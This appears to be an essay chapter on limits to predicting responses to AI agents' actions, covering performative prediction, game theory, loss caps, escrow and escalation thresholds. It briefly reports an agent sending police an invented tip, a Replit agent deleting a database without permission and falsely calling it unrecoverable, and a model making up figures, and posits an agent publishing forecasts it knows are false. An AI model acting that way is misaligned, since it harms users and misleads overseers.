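In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to predict, before anyone had shared a Twitter post, how often users would share it. They used 852 million posts from February 2015 that contained web links, and measured success as the percentage of the variation in shares that their model explained. Always guessing the average would score 0%, and perfect prediction would score 100%.

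The content of the link explained less than 5% of the variation in how widely posts were shared. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, explained nearly 20%. Adding how widely the user's earlier posts had been shared raised the figure to 42%, or 48% for posts with complete data. Combining all the information was hardly better than using past success alone.

Martin and colleagues inferred that much of the remaining variation was due to chance. Their data alone can't establish this, because they measured content crudely, sorting links into topics by the words in their titles. A current language model could read the post and the article, and might detect what makes people angry enough to share it.

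Their simulations of posts spreading through an artificial network of 7 million accounts are better evidence about chance. The simulations repeated each combination of starting account and contagiousness 1,000 times, so any differences between repeats had to be due to chance. At realistic settings, the starting account explained 93% of the variation in how widely posts spread when all posts were equally contagious. When contagiousness varied by just 15% around its average, knowing the starting account and the post's contagiousness exactly explained only 60%, which left 40% to chance.

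Missing data made predictions even less accurate. In a separate simulation, the explained share fell from 80% to below 60% when the typical error in estimating contagiousness rose from 20% to 30%. The exact figures depend on a simplified model of how posts spread, but they show that a small error in estimating a post's contagiousness can cause a large error in predicting its audience.

In the Twitter data, fewer than 3% of posts reached ten or more sharers. An agent that predicted that no post would reach ten sharers would therefore be right more than 97% of the time, but it would miss every post that did.

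A fairly accurate warning system may still miss too many posts for an agent to rely on it alone. Suppose 30 of 1,000 posts will spread, and a program correctly flags 24 of them but also flags 97 harmless ones. Of the 879 posts it doesn't flag, six will spread, or about 0.7%. If a post that spreads costs $1,000 to put right and asking a person beforehand costs $2, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of spreading exceeds 0.2%, so the agent should ask about the unflagged posts too, unless it can find out more about them.

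Simulated people may also make rare responses look rarer than they are. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes that the Twin-2K-500 twins' answers varied much less than the real people's. Suppose customers' anger at an email follows a bell curve, and a customer complains publicly if her anger is more than three standard deviations above average, which happens about once in 740 emails. Simulated customers with the right average but only 80% of the real spread would get that angry about once in 11,300 emails.

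There is good evidence that no agent can reliably predict individual cases of rare responses that spread from person to person, and better data would only partly help. But a company that publishes 100,000 similar posts can predict roughly how many will spread, just as an investor can know the average market impact of many trades without being able to observe the impact of a single trade.

### AI in forecasting tournaments

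AI systems have recently become much better at forecasting public events. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters outscored bots in every quarterly Metaculus comparison from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, three times by a statistically significant margin. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

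In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute's ForecastBench test includes questions about economic data and questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

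The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this fixed human baseline. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and plans to collect new human forecasts. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens the tournament results to exhibition matches but agrees that the machines are now close.

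Some of their accuracy may come from other people's forecasts. In *The copier line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated that none of ForecastBench's 527 entrants had demonstrably beaten the market prices they received with the questions. The shop's agent would have no market price for whether a furniture customer will take Tuesday off.

Tournament questions are usually about whether something will happen, while the agent needs to know what will happen *if* it sends the email, compared with what would happen if it didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such "if" questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there still thought AI was behind the best humans on these questions.

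Vivalt's results are more encouraging, because the effect of a treatment is the difference between acting and not acting. They suggest that current models can predict this difference for the average person in a well-planned experiment, but they don't show that the models can do so for one customer, or for an action that nobody has planned or described in detail.

### Predicting responses to an unusual action

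Forecasters usually start with how often similar events have happened before. AI systems are especially good at finding records of those events, but there may be none when an agent does something unusual. For example, when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip it had invented, nobody had useful statistics on how detectives respond to tips invented by a language model.

When an action has no close precedent, a model has to extrapolate from situations that may differ in important ways. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, tested methods that use language models to predict behaviour from written descriptions of experiments. They found that the predictions could become wildly inaccurate under new conditions and sometimes reversed the true relationship. The usual checks did not detect the problem, so good accuracy on familiar actions would not have revealed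 it.

A clean record is also weak evidence when serious harm is rare. If an agent has sent 300 similar emails and none did serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 emails without serious harm. An unusual action will rarely have that many precedents, and recipients may not have told the agent about harm that did occur.

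An agent's records are also biased if it learns only from the actions it took. Suppose a shop employee reviews 1,000 draft emails, 50 of which would cause a customer a serious loss. The employee stops 100 of the riskiest, including 30 of the harmful ones. The other 900 go out and 20 cause losses, so the loss rate in the shop's records is about 2.2%. If an agent that learned from those records replaced the employee and sent every draft, it would expect the same rate, but the actual rate would be 5%.

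If the agent instead overestimates a risk and stops sending such emails, it may never discover its mistake, like the restaurant owner who stopped ordering from her fish supplier.

Researchers avoid this bias by choosing at random who receives a treatment, as in nearly all of the studies Vivalt used. A shop could likewise choose at random which customers receive which wording of a correction. But it couldn't reasonably send wrong delivery dates to randomly chosen customers to find out which of them would lose a day's pay.

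## When other people respond to the prediction itself

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that when a trusted source publishes an economic forecast, people act on it and so change the outcome. The same happens when a traffic service predicts that a route will be quiet and drivers switch to it until it is busy. An agent could improve many of its predictions by collecting better data, but better data can't solve this problem.

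If other people respond to an agent's labels in this way, some of their responses may be impossible for any agent to predict, however much it knows. That would support the claim that no agent can reliably label response-dependent actions, even if forecasts of ordinary behaviour keep improving.

### A label that makes itself wrong

Suppose the furniture shop's agent orders sofas from many small workshops and can cancel an order free of charge until the workshop cuts the fabric. When the agent labels an order "reversible", the workshops worry that it will cancel, and 80% of them cut the fabric before it can. When it labels an order "permanent", they feel safe and do other jobs first, so only 10% cut the fabric early.

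Suppose "reversible" means that the agent could still cancel most such orders. If the agent labels the order reversible, the label is wrong, because it could cancel only 20% of them. If it labels the order permanent, that is wrong too, because it could then cancel 90%. The agent may know these percentages and still be unable to make either label correct. It could correctly call the order response-dependent, but it would still have to decide whether to place the order without asking anyone.

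The problem arises only if the workshops know the label. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions from public ones, which can change what happens. If the agent keeps its label private, the workshops cut the fabric at the rate they would have anyway, and if that rate is 40%, "reversible" is correct.

Keeping a label private can be difficult, because the agent's behaviour may reveal it. Suppose the agent accepts a workshop's quote within seconds when it thinks it can cancel, but waits for a manager's approval when it thinks it can't. A workshop that gets an order three seconds after sending its quote can then infer that the agent considers the order reversible. The agent could prevent this by waiting equally long before every order, but that would delay all of them.

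A few well-informed workshops are not enough to make the label wrong. Suppose workshops that can't work out the label cut early 40% of the time. If one workshop in ten can work it out, calling an order "reversible" leads 44% of all workshops to cut early, so the label is still correct. If half can work it out, 60% cut early and the label is wrong. The label stays correct as long as fewer than one workshop in four can work it out.

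### A number instead of a label

Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied to Morgenstern by showing that a public forecast can be adjusted for its own effect. Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the predicted winner or the underdog.

Suppose fabric is scarce, so each workshop is keener to cut early when it expects the others to. The agent publishes a forecast *p* of the share that will cut early, and the actual share turns out to be

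f(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*

When the agent forecasts 90%, the share of workshops that cut early is 74%, and when it forecasts 20%, the share is 32%. To find a forecast that comes true, the agent solves *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5. If it forecasts 50%, half of the workshops cut early. Mathematicians call this forecast a *fixed point* of f.

The response doesn't have to follow a straight line for some forecast to be exactly right. The forecast can't be too high at 0% or too low at 100%, so if the actual share changes smoothly as the forecast rises, the two must match at some point in that range.

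This also explains why both labels failed in the earlier example. "Reversible" is roughly a forecast that no workshop will cut early, and "permanent" a forecast that they all will. In fact, 80% cut early after the first label and 10% after the second. If the share falls in a straight line between those points, a forecast of *p* leads to a share of 0.8 − 0.7*p*, and a forecast of about 47% comes true. An agent that can only choose between the two labels can't express that forecast.

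The agent still has to turn its forecast into a decision, and this can bring the problem back. Suppose it pauses to ask the manager whenever its forecast is above 50%, and the workshops see only whether it paused. They then respond as they did to the labels: 80% cut early after any forecast up to 50%, which makes those forecasts too low, and 10% cut early after any higher forecast, which makes those too high. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a real example of such a threshold. School counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed level, so a tiny change in a prediction can make a large difference to a student.

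Smooth responses are more plausible for a crowd than for one person. A single workshop might cut the fabric whenever it thinks the chance of cancellation is above 30%, so its behaviour changes abruptly at that point. If a thousand workshops have different thresholds, the share that cuts early changes gradually. Simon's argument is therefore more useful for forecasting how a group will respond than how one counterparty will.

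The argument has limits even for groups. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Forecasts that are right only on average

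Perdomo showed that a forecaster can cope with abrupt responses by choosing forecasts partly at random. In the example with the pause, the agent could forecast 50% for four orders in every seven and 50.1% for the other three. It pauses only after the higher forecast, and 10% of workshops then cut early, compared with 80% after the lower one. Overall, 50% cut early (4/7 × 80% + 3/7 × 10%), almost exactly the average forecast.

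His theorem covers any such response, however abrupt, as long as the outcome stays within known limits and depends only on the forecast and on facts the forecaster can see. The forecaster can learn by publishing forecasts and watching what happens, without knowing in advance how people will respond. Quadrupling the number of observations roughly halves the remaining error. The forecaster can also make its forecasts right on average for particular groups, such as large workshops and small ones.

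This answers Morgenstern well, but it helps less with labels. Among the agent's orders, 80% of workshops cut early after a forecast of 50%, but 10% do after a forecast of 50.1%. Perdomo's guarantee allows this because, when responses change sharply between nearby forecasts, it covers only checks that treat nearly identical forecasts alike. The shop could use the forecasts to budget for orders it fails to cancel, but not to decide whether it can cancel a particular order.

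### Why an accurate forecast can be a poor one

Companies often train a model on past behaviour, use its predictions, and then retrain it on behaviour that the predictions have changed. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a mathematical framework for studying this loop. The paper calls predictions that influence their own outcomes *performative* and distinguishes two goals for them.

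A model is *performatively stable* if, after people have responded to it, no other model would fit the resulting data better. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error when each model's error is measured after people have responded to that model.

The workshops competing for fabric show how far apart these can be. Count a workshop as 1 if it cuts early and 0 if it doesn't, and score each forecast by its average squared error:

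f(*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (1 − f(*p*))*p*² = 0.2 + 0.2*p* − 0.2*p*²

The forecast of 50% is stable because it comes true, but its error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. A forecast of 0% has an error of only 0.20, even though 20% of the workshops then cut early, because it makes the workshops behave more alike and so easier to predict. A forecast of 100% has the same error, since 80% then cut early.

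Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, in contrast to *learning*, which means fitting people's current behaviour. An agent rewarded for a low squared error would have a reason to publish 0% even though it knew that forecast was false. Squared error also doesn't account for what the shop wants. Forecasts of 0% and 100% have the same error, but four times as many workshops cut early after a forecast of 100%.

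The shop's records also wouldn't show what would have happened under a different forecast. If the agent always forecasts 50% and half of the workshops always cut early, the forecast keeps matching the data, but the data include no cases where the agent forecast 0%. Perdomo constructed a more extreme case, in which a forecast of about 50% is right on average but has an error of about 0.25, while forecasting either 0% or 100% would have reduced the error to 0.01.

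### When retraining settles down

In the simplest form of retraining, the agent publishes a forecast, observes the share that cuts early, and uses that share as its next forecast. The table shows this process for two responses, 0.2 + 0.6*p* and the steeper 1.1 − 1.2*p*. The steeper one could hold only for forecasts between about 10% and 90%. Both have a fixed point at 50%.

| Round | 0.2 + 0.6*p* | 1.1 − 1.2*p* | 1.1 − 1.2*p*, moving halfway each time |
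|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 74% | 38% | 49% |
| 2 | 64% | 64% | 50% |
| 3 | 59% | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 55% | 71% | 50% |

With the gentler response, the forecast's distance from 50% shrinks by 40% each round. With the steeper one, each correction overshoots by more than the last, so the agent moves away from a forecast that would have been right.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

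ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes. The other two numbers describe the *loss*, the penalty for errors, which training is designed to minimise. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from the best fit, and β measures how strongly a change in the data alters the direction in which training adjusts the model. If the loss is half the squared error of a single forecast, γ and β are both 1, so the response must have a slope between −1 and 1. The slopes in the table are 0.6 and −1.2.

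Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest error whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. The response 0.2 + 0.6*p* falls within that range, so its fixed point, 50%, has the highest error of any forecast. If the response were 0.3 + 0.4*p*, the fixed point would still be 50%, but it would have the lowest error.

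Later research has relaxed some of these conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes that people respond to a model's predictions rather than its internal parameters, which lets it extend the analysis of retraining to neural networks. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes another method that slows retraining to prevent large jumps. The last column of the table shows a simple version, in which the agent moves only halfway from its old forecast to the observed share. The forecast reaches 50% in two rounds, though full corrections would have made it diverge.

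The basic framework fits a large service whose users hardly notice individual forecasts, such as one that recommends videos. It assumes that people always respond to the same model in the same way, much as planners who make the fairness assumption ignore how repeated requests affect a person. But a workshop that has lost three orders to late cancellations may cut the fabric early next time, whatever the agent forecasts.

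### Opponents who are also learning

A workshop may study the agent's habits while the agent studies the workshop's. Each then has to predict the other's next move, which depends on what the other expects it to do.

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in this position can learn to predict each other. They assumed that the same game repeats forever, and that each player chooses the best response to their beliefs and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability. Each player's initial beliefs must also contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give the other player's actual strategy a probability above zero.

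Suppose a workshop always cuts the fabric on the first day. The agent initially gives this a 1% chance, and a 99% chance that the workshop tosses a fair coin each time to decide. Each first-day cut doubles the agent's odds that the workshop always cuts on the first day. After seven in a row the agent is 56% sure, and after ten it is 91% sure. If it had started at 0%, it would keep forecasting a 50% chance of a first-day cut no matter how many it saw.

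In 1997 another economist, John Nachbar, argued that strategic players may find this condition very hard to meet. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, explain the difficulty with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other chooses heads with some fixed but unknown probability. One choice will then almost always look slightly better, so a rational player makes that choice with certainty. As a result, neither player behaves as the other thinks possible.

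Foster and Young then proved a broader result that doesn't depend on what the players initially believe. In their example, two players each choose heads or tails to win snacks or drinks, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. If player A expects B to play tails, and so plays tails too, B will play heads if B predicts this, and A's prediction will be wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them intends to choose at random.

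But a rational player chooses at random only when both options are worth exactly the same to her. If B thinks there is a 12.7% chance that A will play heads, B will choose at random only if her tastes for the four prizes make her two options equal at exactly 12.7%. Her tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, while only a finite number of predictions are possible after any given number of rounds, so the chance of an exact balance is zero.

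That argument covers players who think only about the current round, and the theorem extends it to players who plan ahead. It assumes that:

- one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their options;
- small random differences in the payoffs are private;
- both players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's past actions.

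Under these conditions, at least one player will almost certainly never learn to predict the other, so large errors keep recurring however long the game lasts. Perdomo's method could still keep a player's forecasts right on average, because the underlying algorithms work against any opponent, but it wouldn't reveal what the opponent intends to do next.

### Predictors that can consult each other

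Two programs that predict each other by simulation may never finish, since each has to simulate the other simulating it. A program could also obtain a prediction of its own output and then do the opposite, as *Reflective Oracles* (2015) points out, so no ordinary procedure can predict every program.

The paper proposed a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that tells programs whether a given program's chance of outputting 1 is above or below some number. If the chance equals that number, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program asks whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the less likely one. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program is equally likely to output 1 or 0, so neither answer is wrong.

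*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses these oracles to construct a very large class of strategies. The class contains every strategy that a computer could follow and the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the class they face. Earlier classes were much smaller. In one, for a repeated game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other, every strategy cooperates until a chosen round or until the other player betrays it. Adding "copy the other player's last move" to that class is enough to make the best response fall outside it.

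In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one. Leike and Taylor worked on both papers. If the players know the game, they eventually come close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

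If the players don't know the game, the result requires them to use *Thompson sampling*, which means picking one explanation of the world at random, favouring the more probable ones, and acting for a while as if it were true. Neither result contradicts Foster and Young, whose players don't know each other's payoffs and never choose an action that looks even slightly worse than another.

These results prove that mutual prediction is not always contradictory, but no company could use them to build a reliable predictor, because the oracle is only *limit-computable*. A program can produce answers that get closer and closer to the oracle's, but it can't determine when they are close enough.

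The results also offer little protection against permanent harm. Leike and colleagues show that without Thompson sampling, a player may forever avoid a safe action that it wrongly expects to be disastrous. Thompson sampling leads the player to try such actions, some of which may really be disastrous. The theorem compares what the player can expect from its current position with the best anyone could do from there. A player that has ruined its prospects can therefore meet this standard, because nothing better is available to it. Players also don't usually learn how others would have responded to actions they never took, which an agent needs to know before doing something unusual.

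### Who has a reason to prove a label wrong

A shop that orders from the same workshop every week comes closest to Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, especially if the workshop follows a simple routine that the agent has considered possible. But the theorem sets no general limit on how long learning takes, and the agent may have only a few orders to learn from.

Foster and Young's conditions better fit a shop and a fraudster who keeps testing which payments the shop can recall. If the agent checks payments more carefully on Mondays, the fraudster will move to Tuesdays. Real fraudsters have habits and make mistakes, so they may be easier to predict than the theorem's perfectly rational players. Foster and Young also note that the players' average behaviour can follow a regular pattern even when neither can predict the other's next move, so the shop might still be able to forecast its yearly losses.

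Most people affected by an agent's mistakes are not its adversaries. A customer who takes Tuesday off because the agent emailed her the wrong delivery date doesn't know how the agent labelled that email and gains nothing by proving the label wrong, so the agent's prediction doesn't change what she does.

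## Labelling by limits instead of by prediction

If a shop can accept the most it could lose from an action, its agent doesn't have to predict how the customer will respond. Suppose the furniture shop lets its agent refund up to $50 without asking. A mistaken refund then costs the shop at most $50, whether the customer returns the money, keeps it or never notices it.

An agent can tell that the capped refund is safe without predicting the response, because it only has to know the worst plausible one. This contradicts the second step of the argument that no agent can reliably label response-dependent actions, which assumed that a reliable label requires a reliable prediction. Strictly speaking, the cap changes the action from an unlimited refund, which is response-dependent, to a refund of up to $50, which counts as reversible because even the worst plausible response leaves an acceptable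 residue.

The planning model of Canonaco and colleagues works in a similar way. It contains no probabilities, so it can't give the expected cost of undoing an action, but it can sometimes give the maximum. For example, their shopping program can always undo adding an item to the cart in one step, even if nobody knows how often items sell out.

### Keeping the possible loss small

The simplest limit is a cap on money. The trading program that gave away $441,780 of memecoins would have lost at most $10 if its wallet had blocked transfers above that amount. The cap has to be in the wallet, not just in the program's instructions, because the program was already trying to send only a small amount.

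A small transaction doesn't always have a small maximum loss. Someone who buys $1,000 of shares can lose at most $1,000, but someone who borrows and sells $1,000 of shares has to buy them back later, and the price could rise without limit.

Limiting the number of recipients is a weaker protection. If a mistaken email goes to one person instead of 500, it is much less likely that someone will act on it before the correction arrives, but the limit doesn't restrict what that one person does. The false murder tip, for example, went to only one police department.

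### Giving people nothing to rely on yet

An agent can also make others wait before they can rely on its action. It can hold an email for ten minutes before sending it, or make an offer that takes effect only if a manager confirms it by noon. With *escrow*, a neutral party holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive, so a mistaken buyer doesn't have to recover money that the seller has already spent.

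Software publishers can now do something similar on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced a queue where automated systems can upload new package versions, which nobody can install until a human maintainer approves them with a second proof of identity. Since September, maintainers have had to wait for a malware scan before approving, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

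People can also wait before relying on someone else's action. In September 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of popular npm packages, which stayed available for about two hours. Help Net Security's *GitHub delays version updates so malware gets caught first* (2026) reports that Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes software updates, now waits at least three days before proposing most new releases. The delay also helps an honest publisher who notices a mistake on the first day, because many users won't have been offered the faulty version yet.

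The delay is useful only if someone finds the problem in the meantime. A GitHub product manager told Help Net Security that the delay does little against a backdoor that lies dormant in a release until after the delay ends.

### npm's conditions for removing a package

Some institutions publish the conditions for reversing an action, so an agent can look them up. Contract law sets such conditions for some offers, and npm sets them for packages. Under npm's current policy, a publisher can remove a new package in the first 72 hours if no other package in the public registry depends on it. After that, the publisher can still remove it if it has no such dependents, had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and has a single owner.

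The rule exists because removing a package can harm the people who use it. In March 2016 a developer removed his packages from npm, and many projects that needed one of them, a few lines of code called left-pad, stopped working. npm apologised and limited unrestricted removal to the first 24 hours after publication, according to its statement in ADTmag (2016). It later extended the period to 72 hours, and npm (2020) added the current conditions for older packages.

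An agent can't count on having 72 hours to remove its package, because somebody could publish another package that depends on it after only ten minutes, and then the agent can no longer remove it. But the agent knows before publishing that, at worst, it can still *deprecate* the package, which leaves it available but warns everyone who downloads it. That may be good enough for clumsy code, but not for dangerous code.

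The conditions also measure other people's use imperfectly. A company's private project doesn't count as a dependent, although its downloads do count. OpenSSF, an open-source software security foundation, notes that download counts can be inflated. So in principle, a stranger could prevent the removal of an older package by downloading it 300 times.

Even a successful removal may not undo much. An older post, npm's *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, warned that several thousand other registries copied every new public package within two or three seconds, and that npm couldn't make them delete it. If the package contained a password, the publisher would have only seconds to undo the leak, although the removal command might work for days. The publisher would have to change the password.

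### An "unknown" label

When an agent can't find a limit, it can label the action "unknown" and ask a person. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) argues that forcing a model to answer yes or no may hide uncertainty that an operator would want to review.

The opposite default can be dangerous. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) describe software that undoes an agent's earlier steps when a task fails. If the software can't find a way to undo a step, it treats the step as having no side effects, which they acknowledge is a simplification. A flight booking with no known cancellation command would then be treated like a search for flights.

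Asking also has a cost, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything. Let *p* be the chance that an action has a permanent bad outcome, *L* the cost of that outcome and *c* the cost of asking. If the person would always catch the mistake, the agent should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*

If asking costs $5 and the bad outcome costs $2,000, the threshold is 5/2,000, or 0.25%. At a 1% risk, the expected loss is $20, so asking is worthwhile. At 0.1%, it is $2, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

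*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proved that this cut-off minimises the expected cost if the agent's estimates of its own accuracy are correct. Because the threshold is so low, small errors in those estimates matter. An agent that underestimates every risk by one percentage point would act without asking until the true risk reached 1.25%, when the expected loss is $25.

They also tested how eight language models choose between acting on a prediction and passing it to a person. The models predicted human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel. Even when the researchers stated how accurate such predictions were, the models used very different cut-offs. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act on the prediction or pass it on when accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano reached that point at about 91%.

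Training largely fixed this. A small Qwen model that learned to calculate the expected cost made the right choice in almost every test. But when the researchers stopped giving it the accuracy, it made up figures, and its score fell to about 84%. The rule is easy to teach, but the agent still needs a way to estimate *p*.

### How much evidence a low threshold needs

One source for *p* is the agent's record. If the true failure rate were 0.25%, the chance of 1,200 independent cases without a failure would be 0.9975^1,200, or about 5%. An agent therefore needs about 1,200 comparable cases, all without failure, to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.25%. If one case fails, it needs about 1,900 in total.

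Good agents will often fail this test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1%, well below the threshold, has only a 30% chance of getting through 1,200 cases without a failure. Having a person check each case in the meantime would cost $6,000.

Rare large losses make the problem worse because the agent also has to estimate *L*. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 bad outcomes cost $1,000 and the other one costs $1 million. The average loss is then about $2,000, and half of that comes from the $1 million loss. An agent that had recorded 100 bad outcomes would probably have seen only $1,000 losses, so it would set its threshold at 0.5%, twice as high as it should be. At a failure rate of 0.25%, the $1 million loss happens on average only once in 400,000 actions.

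In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to certify a limit on an agent's average loss in a simulation where losses varied in size. With 40,000 records, the lowest limit their method could certify was 1.4% of the largest possible loss, although the true average was 0.35%. Quadrupling the records lowered that limit to 0.9%, or 0.8% in eight of 20 repetitions. Their method is cautious, and other methods might need less data. It also requires knowing the largest possible loss, which is possible when payments are capped but not when a complaint might spread.

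### Labelling only the clear cases

An agent that can't label every action accurately may still be able to label some accurately. In *selective classification*, a program labels only the cases where its confidence is high enough and leaves the rest to a person. *GLiDE* (2026) defines *coverage* as the share of cases that the program labels itself and *selective risk* as the share of those labels that are wrong. If a program labels 600 of 1,000 emails and makes three mistakes, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 0.5%. Raising the required confidence usually lowers both.

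Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *READY or Not* with 16 AI systems that answered 750 questions about patients' medical records. Each system stated its confidence in its answers, and those with confidence below a threshold went to a hypothetical reviewer assumed to be right 90% of the time. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the cases and checked them on the other half.

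Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To show that the system and reviewer together met a target of 76%, the reviewer had to check 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Chatrath and colleagues had required 81% on the first half of the cases, to leave a margin. If the reviewer had received answers at random, they would have had to check nearly half of either system's answers to reach the same accuracy. Stated confidence, particularly Sonnet 5's, was therefore useful for choosing which answers to review, but 76% is far below the 99.75% that the $5 example requires.

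Agents have come closer on narrower tasks. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent handled 251 decisions itself, 69% of the total, and 250 of them were valid. If the decisions were independent, this result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.9%, more than seven times the threshold.

*Proxy Confidence* (2026) found that an agent's stated confidence barely beat chance at detecting the most important mistakes. Having a second model judge the agent's actions worked better. When a person reviewed the half that looked least trustworthy, the other half was 5 to 30 percentage points more accurate than without this selection.

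All of these tests measured whether the agent's own answer or action was correct, but a correct action can still cause a permanent loss. The furniture shop's agent might email a customer the delivery date as planned, and the shop might change the date after she has booked unpaid leave. The agent would have been right to be confident in its email, but that confidence doesn't measure how likely she was to book leave because of it.

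### Revising the label

An agent has to label an action before taking it, but it can change the label as it learns more. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents recognise when they shouldn't act. In 97 of its 263 pairs of tasks, the reason to stop appears only after the agent has started using its tools.

Other people's responses are often the most useful new information. Suppose 20% of the shop's customers need unpaid leave to receive a delivery and would lose $150 if the date were wrong. Of these customers, 60% reply to ask for an exact time, compared with 10% of the others. So a customer who asks has a 60% chance of needing leave, and one who doesn't has a 10% chance. If the date changes, the expected loss is $90 for a customer who asked and $15 for one who didn't, so a $20 phone call is worthwhile only for customers who asked.

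The agent can make better use of such replies by acting in stages. It could first email 20 of the 500 customers and wait a few hours. If several reply that they have already booked leave, it can hold the other 480 emails until the date is certain.

A label can also be too pessimistic. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's database without permission and told him that he couldn't restore it. But he could, using saved checkpoints, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*. If he had believed the agent and given up, the false label might have made the loss permanent.

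### Responses missing from the list

Some limits hold whatever people do, such as a $10 cap on each transfer from a wallet. Other limits depend on a list of plausible responses. The shop might assume that a wrong date costs a customer at most a day's pay, and overlook a customer who postpones a hospital appointment to be at home.

Even a firm limit may cover only part of the harm. If a customer tells others that the agent gives refunds on request, and 2,000 people get $50 each, the shop loses $100,000 without exceeding its per-refund limit. It could also cap total daily refunds, but then customers with genuine claims might have to wait.

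Total limits can also direct checks to the wrong actions. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues gave each 20-step task a risk budget and required extra checks once the agent had used it up. With the same amount of computation, the share of tasks with a serious harmful error rose from 7.0% to 11.8%, because the budget often ran out early and the extra checks then fell on low-risk actions near the end.

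An agent therefore doesn't need to predict responses when a system can enforce a limit on the loss that matters, as it often can with money. But no system can limit what someone does after reading a message, so the agent has to rely on a list of plausible responses. Making that list is also a kind of prediction, though it is easier than predicting which response will come.

### When waiting makes things worse

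People also respond to delays. Suppose the furniture shop waits a day before telling 500 customers their delivery date, and 2% of them lose patience and cancel. If each order would have earned $100, the delay costs the shop $1,000. Suppose also that there was only a 5% chance of the date changing that day, and that a change would have cost 50 customers $150 each. Sending the emails immediately would then have caused an expected loss of only $375.

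Delay can be dangerous when the problem already exists. Dependabot doesn't hold back security updates, because users would remain exposed to a flaw that attackers already know about. A conditional offer may also lose a buyer who needs a firm price.

### Many agents within their limits

A limit on each agent doesn't limit what many agents do together. Suppose 10,000 shops use agents built on the same model. Each agent can place an order of up to $2,000, and each order has a 0.25% chance of being a mistake that loses the full amount. If the mistakes are independent, about 25 agents make one, and the total loss is about $50,000. But if the agents all rely on the same supplier's document, and either all misread it or all read it correctly, there is a 0.25% chance that they lose $20 million and a 99.75% chance that they lose nothing.

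The expected loss is $50,000 in both cases, and *p* × *L* is $5 for each agent, so the approval rule gives the same result. A clean record may not help either, because 1,200 agents correctly reading the same document is closer to one successful test than to 1,200.

Small orders from many agents can also move a market price together, as in the example of 10,000 brokerage customers whose agents misread the same announcement. If those agents all sell at once, the price may fall enough to trigger other agents' standing instructions to sell, so rules meant to limit each agent's losses can increase everyone else's.

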